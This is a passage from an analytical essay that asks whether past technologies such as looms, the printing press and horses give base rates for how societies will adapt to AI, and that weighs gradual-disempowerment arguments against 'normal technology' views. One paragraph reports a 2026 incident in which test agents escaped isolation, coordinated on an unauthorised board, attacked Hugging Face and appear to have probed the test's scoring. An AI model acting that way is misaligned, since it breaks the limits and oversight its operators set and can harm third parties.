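| All groups, living standards after 100 years | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 29–71% |
| All groups, survival | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 55–73% |

Of the compiler's rules, the choice of which groups to count changes the result most. Counting all groups instead of only nations lowers the midpoint of the range by 25 percentage points for living standards after 30 years, 33 points for living standards after 100 years and 36 points for survival. No nation is coded as a plain "no" in any column. People who say that societies adapted to past technologies are usually counting nations, and these codes support the claim fairly well for nations.

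With a 100-year window, using survival instead of living standards as the test raises the middle of the range by about 15 points. Lengthening the window from 30 to 100 years raises it by 8 points for nations and doesn't change it for the full set of groups. This is surprising given the long dispute over British wages, but the longer window does change individual verdicts. The weavers go from doubtful to no, the Indian producers go from no to doubtful, and computing drops out because its 100-year outcome won't be known until 2071. Such changes can easily cancel out in a set this small.

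When the doubtful codes are all decided in the same direction, they affect the result even more than the choice of groups does. Four of them together move the 30-year result for all groups from 25 to 75 per cent. No single one moves it by more than 13 points, so a compiler would have to settle several of them to narrow the range much. Two of the four, Spain and computing, are disputes about which measure of income to use, which a more precise rule in step 3 would settle but better data would not.

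The codes also allow a small specification curve, which shows the base rate for every way of deciding the doubtful cases. A row of the table with four doubtful cases can be decided in 16 ways, a row with three in eight, and so on, giving 35 results across the six rows. They range from 25 to 100 per cent. Nine are below 50 per cent, seven are exactly 50 and 19 are above. All nine results below 50 per cent concern living standards and come from the full set of groups, and all three results of 100 per cent come from nations.

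The median of the 35 results is 57 per cent, but it would be a mistake to quote it as the base rate. Twenty of the 35 come from the 30-year window because that window has the most doubtful cases, and the six rows answer different questions. Simonsohn and colleagues mention a much stricter standard, proposed by the economist Edward Leamer in 1983, under which a researcher calls a relationship robust only if it holds in every model she tries. The claim that most groups adapted does not meet that standard here. The strongest claim that does is that at least a quarter of the groups with a code adapted.

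Even that claim depends on excluding the missing and unfinished cases. If each of them could have gone either way, the range for all groups widens to 17–83 per cent at both 30 and 100 years. Five of the twelve cases have no code for living standards after 100 years, so the missing codes matter as much as the disputed ones.

Grouping related cases changes the ranges less. The twelve cases fall into six clusters (farming, irrigation, the ship, muskets, textiles, and the three American cases). If each cluster counts once, the range for all groups becomes 21 to 79 per cent at 30 years, 33 to 79 per cent at 100 years, and 64 to 78 per cent for survival. Each endpoint moves by less than ten points. But only four clusters have any code for living standards, so these percentages describe very few separate histories.

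### Why these percentages are not an estimate

The twelve chosen cases illustrate the method but don't estimate the true rate at which groups adapt. They break the procedure's first rule because they are all famous, several of them for ending badly.

In the second step, eight technologies and five positions give up to 40 entries, but the cases fill only 12 of them, and none of those is a group of customers. If a compiler added the buyers of British cloth in three foreign countries and found that all three groups had gained, the range for all groups at 100 years would rise from 29–71 per cent to 50–80 per cent.

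Searching for groups that fared badly would lower the share that adapted. The twelve leave out the Moriori, whom invaders with muskets nearly wiped out, as well as the lamplighters who lost their work to electric light and the typists who lost theirs to the computer. Some of the 28 empty entries would stay empty. For the rest, the compiler would have to look up every group, or a random sample of them, before the share could be an estimate of anything beyond these twelve.

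## Does AI belong in this class at all?

Even with a complete and unbiased record of past transitions, the rate at which groups adapted would be a misleading guide to AI if they adapted for reasons that no longer apply. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove those reasons. Their argument for gradual disempowerment is the most direct challenge to counting AI alongside steam and electricity.

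### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Applied to past technologies, the argument has six steps.

1. Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, though nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also cannot run without human work and thought.
3. Earlier technologies replaced particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, so economies, states and cultures still needed people.
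4. AI could replace human work and thought in almost every role.
5. People would then lose the influence that comes from being needed, and with it much of their power to steer on purpose.
6. So the fact that societies adapted to earlier technologies is weak evidence that they will adapt to AI.

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the second step with a cup of coffee, which farmers, shippers and baristas supply because the customer can pay. She can pay mostly because somebody wants her work. For states, they cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers' need for taxes and soldiers helped make governments more responsive. Culture's dependence on people limits the harm an idea can do, because a belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. AI systems could keep spreading such a belief after its followers were gone.

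The second step needs a correction, because being needed isn't enough to give people influence. Planters in the Americas needed the labour of enslaved Africans for more than three centuries and got it by force. People gain influence when others need their work and they are able to refuse it. Hand-loom weavers could refuse, but by the 1830s the mill owners no longer needed them, and Parliament rejected the bill to regulate their pay. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have done abhorrent things while relying on people, but reply that people still kept some influence, and that societies that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed.

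Kulveit and colleagues argue that one obvious remedy, taxing the owners of AI to pay everyone an income, moves the problem to the state. A government has less reason to care whether its citizens are productive and cooperative if it pays them out of AI profits instead of relying on their taxes. The citizens also come to depend on the government for their income.

Rising pay would not refute the argument either. Kulveit and colleagues include a curve, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow while AI takes over tasks and then collapse before it has taken them all. An invented economy shows how this can happen. Suppose that machines do a share φ of all tasks and people do the rest, that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, and that there are ten units of machine work for every unit of human work. One standard formula for output is then

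Y = 1 / (φ²/10 + (1 − φ)²),

and the wage, meaning the output that a little more human work would add, is

w = ((1 − φ) × Y)².

| Share of tasks that machines do | Output | Wage | People's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first, machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable, as cheap machine-made yarn did for weavers. Once machines do more than about 70 per cent of tasks, too many people compete for too few tasks. By 91 per cent, a person earns only what a machine earns for the same work. An observer who looked at this economy at 70 per cent would therefore conclude that its workers had adapted very well. The collapse is not inevitable, because a society could stop partway by keeping some tasks for people, through law or preference.

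### What helped people adapt before

The third and fourth steps are easier to judge if we ask what helped people through earlier transitions and whether AI leaves it in place.

New work did the most to help people adapt to past transitions, because displaced people, or at least their children, could move to tasks that machines didn't do. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a calculator did the sums but people still decided which sums to do, whereas AI systems increasingly do both. *Hooray! Post-Fordism Is Finally Here!*, an essay by an economic historian, discusses whether AI will raise the demand for workers or replace them, and suggests that history can offer some guidance.

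Employment data do not yet settle whether AI belongs in this class. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated their study of young American workers, under a title that begins *No Widespread Displacement*. They estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Their estimate of this gap had been 13 per cent in August 2025 and 16 per cent that November. The gap is relative, so it doesn't mean that 19 per cent of these workers lost their jobs. It would also appear if employment in exposed jobs fell from 100 to 90 while employment among the peers rose from 100 to 111.

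The automation of telephone exchanges hurt operators already in the job, while young women who started work later mostly found other jobs. With AI, by contrast, the young have fallen behind first. We can't tell from the gap whether they have found other work, or what will happen to older workers, whose experience may protect them only until AI systems can do more of what they do.

Radiology is a reason to be cautious about inferring job losses from what AI can do. Narayanan notes in slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told people to stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan adds that this does not seem to be because anyone has identified something radiologists do better than AI, and suggests that a job may be more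 than a bundle of tasks.

Slow spread also helped by giving children time to choose a different trade from their parents'. Narayanan's slides estimate that about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. Those estimates predate 2026. Esposito and Zhang report more recently that 45 per cent of employed adults use it at work, but that figure doesn't show whether AI now assists a much larger share of work hours. In the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI has removed one buffer. In the 1990s people often learned to use the internet at work or at a friend's house before they paid for it at home, whereas new AI features reach everyone at once.

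When work disappeared, many people emigrated. More than 50 million Europeans left between 1815 and 1930, and those who stayed gained too, because employers had fewer workers to choose from. Alan Taylor and Jeffrey Williamson estimated in 1997 that emigration between 1870 and 1910 raised Irish wages by about a third. Settlers often took their farmland from Indigenous peoples, for whom the migration was a disaster. Emigration would help less with AI, because software can reach most countries at the same time and rich countries now restrict immigration much more than the United States restricted European arrivals in 1900. Some countries may adopt AI more slowly than others, but few would admit everyone who lost work elsewhere.

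People also had bargaining power, because employers needed their labour and rulers needed their taxes and military service. This is still true. Individual income and payroll taxes supplied about five-sixths of American federal revenue in the 2024 fiscal year. Soldiers can also refuse orders. Nicholas II lost his throne in 1917 after troops in Petrograd stopped firing on crowds and joined them. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated police and armies to weaken this check on rulers.

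Pensioners show that political rights can outlast economic usefulness, since most of them no longer work yet politicians still court them. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day and defend the system partly for that reason. No large society has yet tried to keep those rights when hardly anyone's work was needed.

Finally, earlier tools had no aims of their own, but an incident in July 2026 makes it harder to say the same of AI. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that their main purpose seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring worked. A single incident during a test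 doesn't show that such systems have lasting aims, but no loom or dynamo did anything comparable. Gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on AI systems having their own aims, because competition between firms and states could push people aside even if every system did as its owner wished.

### Slow diffusion and human control

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the fourth step. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they expect that people and organisations will stay in control of advanced AI, and that controlling it will make up a growing share of human work. In his slides, Narayanan compares this with the Industrial Revolution, which also redefined nearly all work.

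Narayanan and Kapoor explain their confidence in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that AI helps or harms people when somebody deploys it, so individuals, firms and governments have many chances to intervene after a system exists. Their example is medicine. Most American doctors in one survey used AI, but that included software that transcribes dictated notes. Only 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. Malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation give doctors good reasons not to hand decisions over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can control AI systems without first giving them the right values, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The July incident counts against that last claim, at least for systems under test.

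Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the reply that societies will keep control of AI. A firm that insists on careful human oversight will be slower than a competitor that doesn't, and will lose customers to it. Malpractice law can prevent this among doctors because it applies to every doctor in the country. No comparable law applies to rival states that are automating their armies. Narayanan and Kapoor write that limits on AI's power are "(and should be)" external to the systems, and they call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. Their view therefore describes how societies could keep control, but is much weaker evidence that they will.

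Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger case about speed, but it assumes that developers can't build very capable AI without putting it to use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* examines this assumption, asking whether developers could build such AI "in an ivory tower". Narayanan argues in his slides that AI has already learned what it can from the internet and must now learn from being used. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of improving itself and overcome the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. They reply that these obstacles are outside the AI and would remain, but accept in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves such self-improvement.

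### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios of AI catastrophe describe a society that puts up little opposition, with feedback that only makes matters worse. Disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance, including from the Luddites and the Swing rioters, and he sees an early version of it in the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, hunger strikes against AI companies, and attempts to corrupt the data that developers train on. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the farm labourers of the Swing riots were. They would face a rival bloc of people whose living depends on the AI industry.

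He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's tradition of protecting workers may soften the shock there, and the Communist Party can restrict AI in China for its own reasons. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be the single global process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life that comes from expecting very advanced AI, possibly before anyone has built it. People who believe that machines are about to take over might stop them, which would make the belief false.

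Jedlička's examples are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. The British government sent about 12,000 troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking a capital crime, and Jedlička grants that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. But Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, in *Captain Swing* (1969), judged the Swing riots the most effective machine-breaking of the nineteenth century, because threshing machines did not return on the old scale.

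A strike works because an employer needs the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, resistance has its best chance while people are still needed, which is a further problem because the damage will not yet be obvious. Jedlička's view is closer to theirs than it seems. He thinks some futures could still end in disempowerment, and he warns that it would be survivorship bias to believe societies will correct themselves because they have done so before.

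### Printing presses, species and horses

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) classes AI with past inventions and reasons mainly from the printing press. The press helped to bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions. In his view, it also contributed to the wars of religion and later spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, but anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. Nobody at the time foresaw these effects. He concludes that we should adopt "radical agnosticism" about AI, treat every specific scenario, including human extinction, as unlikely, and go ahead with it.

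The printing press resembles AI in spreading and reshaping ideas, but it copied what people wrote and didn't compose or decide anything. It is also a single case, which Cowen chose knowing how things turned out. The people who judge it today inherited the world it helped shape, so their judgment leaves out the views of those who died in the wars of religion.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He thinks Cowen infers "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, nobody would be comforted by not knowing what the aliens wanted. Listing a hundred things they might want and giving each a 1 per cent chance wouldn't help either, since the scenarios needn't be equally likely. Alexander then uses two base rates to show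 that base rates alone can't settle the question. None of the hundred or so major inventions since farming has wiped out humanity, which gives a rate near 0 per cent. But about a dozen times, a species of early human gave rise to a more intelligent one that wiped it out, which gives a rate near 100 per cent. His own estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 33 per cent.

The second class resembles AI in one important way, because it concerns the arrival of something more intelligent, but it is shaky evidence. *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* seem to have lived in East Africa at the same time for several hundred thousand years, so if one replaced the other, it did so slowly. Some of the older species may have evolved into the next one rather than dying out. The best case for replacement is the Neanderthals, who disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years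 of modern humans spreading across Europe. Neanderthals were a related group rather than an earlier stage of our own species, and most people outside Africa still carry 1 or 2 per cent of their DNA.

The class also has the opposite of survivorship bias. We are the only human species left, so every other one counts as a failure, though many would have vanished anyway. If a mammal species lasts about a million years on average and the risk of extinction stays constant, its chance of surviving for two million years is e⁻², or 14 per cent, even without a more intelligent rival. Widening the class to less intelligent relatives that live alongside us would add chimpanzees and gorillas, which have survived. But their survival now depends heavily on what people decide, so they count as successes if the measure is survival and as failures if it is control over their own future.

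Working horses are a closer match for the argument about labour. Earlier machines increased the demand for horses, since railways needed them to haul goods to and from the stations, and a forecaster in 1880 could have said that horses always found new work. Tractors, lorries and cars later took over horses' work, and the number of horses and mules in American farms and towns fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. In *A Farewell to Alms*, Gregory Clark pointed out that horses could have kept their jobs at a low enough wage, but that wage no longer paid for their feed. Wages in the invented economy could fall below the cost of living in the same way.

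Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people start with property, votes and a say in what gets built. Hindsight also biases this class, because writers pick the horse for its sad ending. Dogs lost much of their herding and guarding work but became more numerous, because people like their company. Horses have also recovered somewhat, mostly for riding. These animals may live pleasantly, but they are relatively disempowered, since that life lasts only as long as their owners remain fond of them.

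Comparisons with species and horses both treat AI as a rival population. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this. In a passage that the Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes, they complain that both utopian and dystopian visions treat AI as "akin to a separate species". Choosing between the classes therefore depends on a prior position on what AI is.

### Reference class tennis

Alexander calls this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", a term from the forum LessWrong. Each person answers the other's reference class with one that favours their own view, and neither has a reason to stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, used the phrase in 2010 about his disagreement with Robin Hanson over AI. He preferred to drop the analogies and reason about causes, even if this gave him only vague predictions.

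*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* makes the same complaint, using a hydrogen bomb as its example. Someone who wants to know what a 100-megaton bomb would do shouldn't start with an economic growth model, because the model doesn't include such events. A forecaster first needs a rough idea of how the technology works, and can use past trends only if that idea suggests they will continue. This is good advice, but it relies mostly on the rough idea, and the microprocessor scare of 1978 shows how wrong such ideas can be.

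Sceptics make the serious charge that no evidence about present systems can count against the view that AI belongs in no reference class. If somebody mentions that earlier technologies created jobs, defenders of the view reply that AI is different. If somebody mentions bottlenecks, they reply that sufficiently intelligent AI will get round them. The AI they describe doesn't exist yet, so they can change its properties to answer each objection.

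Even if AI is unprecedented, so were some earlier transitions. The Economist's *The AI boom* accepts that AI capable of almost any task could break with history, but notes that the sustained growth that came with steam was also unprecedented. An article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine (2025) says that railways and computers raised equally far-reaching hopes and fears. Krugman (2026), in *The Economics of Technological Change*, calls AI unprecedented but still turns to the history of technology for guidance.

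The charge is fair when someone merely asserts that AI is different. It is weaker when they name the difference and explain why it matters, as Kulveit and colleagues do. They propose measurements that could show whether they are right, such as AI's own share of national output and the proportion of major business decisions that AI systems make. Their wage curve weakens the test, however, because pay could rise for years before falling. Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is also hard to test. They describe it as almost a tautology to those who share it, and say that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt it.

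A middle course is to keep all the classes and count each case according to its similarity to AI. If x is 1 when a case ended badly and 0 when it didn't, and w is the weight for similarity, the estimated risk is

(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …).

We can see how this affects the disagreement by giving each of Alexander's hundred inventions a weight of 1 and varying the weight of the dozen successor species.

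| Weight of one succession | Estimated risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1/12 | 1% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 4 | 32% |
| 10 | 55% |

Anyone who accepts Alexander's 33 per cent would have to treat one succession as about as informative as four inventions, though Alexander didn't reach his figure this way. The method doesn't determine which weight is right, but it changes the question from which class to use to how much each case should count, and people can give partial answers to that. Weighting can't fix problems with the cases, and a forecaster would still have to reduce both counts where cases are related, as with any other class.

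There is some evidence that comparing a case with similar past ones improves forecasts. In 2007 Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong asked experts to predict the decisions made in eight conflicts. Experts who used unaided judgement were right 32 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. When experts listed similar past cases and rated their similarity, and the researchers derived forecasts from those ratings, 46 per cent of the forecasts were right. Conflicts have many precedents, though, so the gain would probably be smaller for AI.

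The weight of each past transition should depend on whether the conditions that helped people adapt still hold with AI, and the compiler should fix the scoring rule before she applies it. The Moriori had no time to prepare, nowhere to go and nothing to bargain with. American workers during electrification had decades to adjust, new kinds of job and a vote, at least if they were white men. Electrification should count for more if AI leaves most of those conditions in place, and the Moriori and the horses should count for more if it removes them. In 2026 governments still depend on people's earnings and most workers still have jobs, so electrification should count for more. The compiler would have to shift weight to the Moriori and the horses if the employment gap among the young spread to workers in their forties, or if governments came to draw most of their revenue from AI companies.
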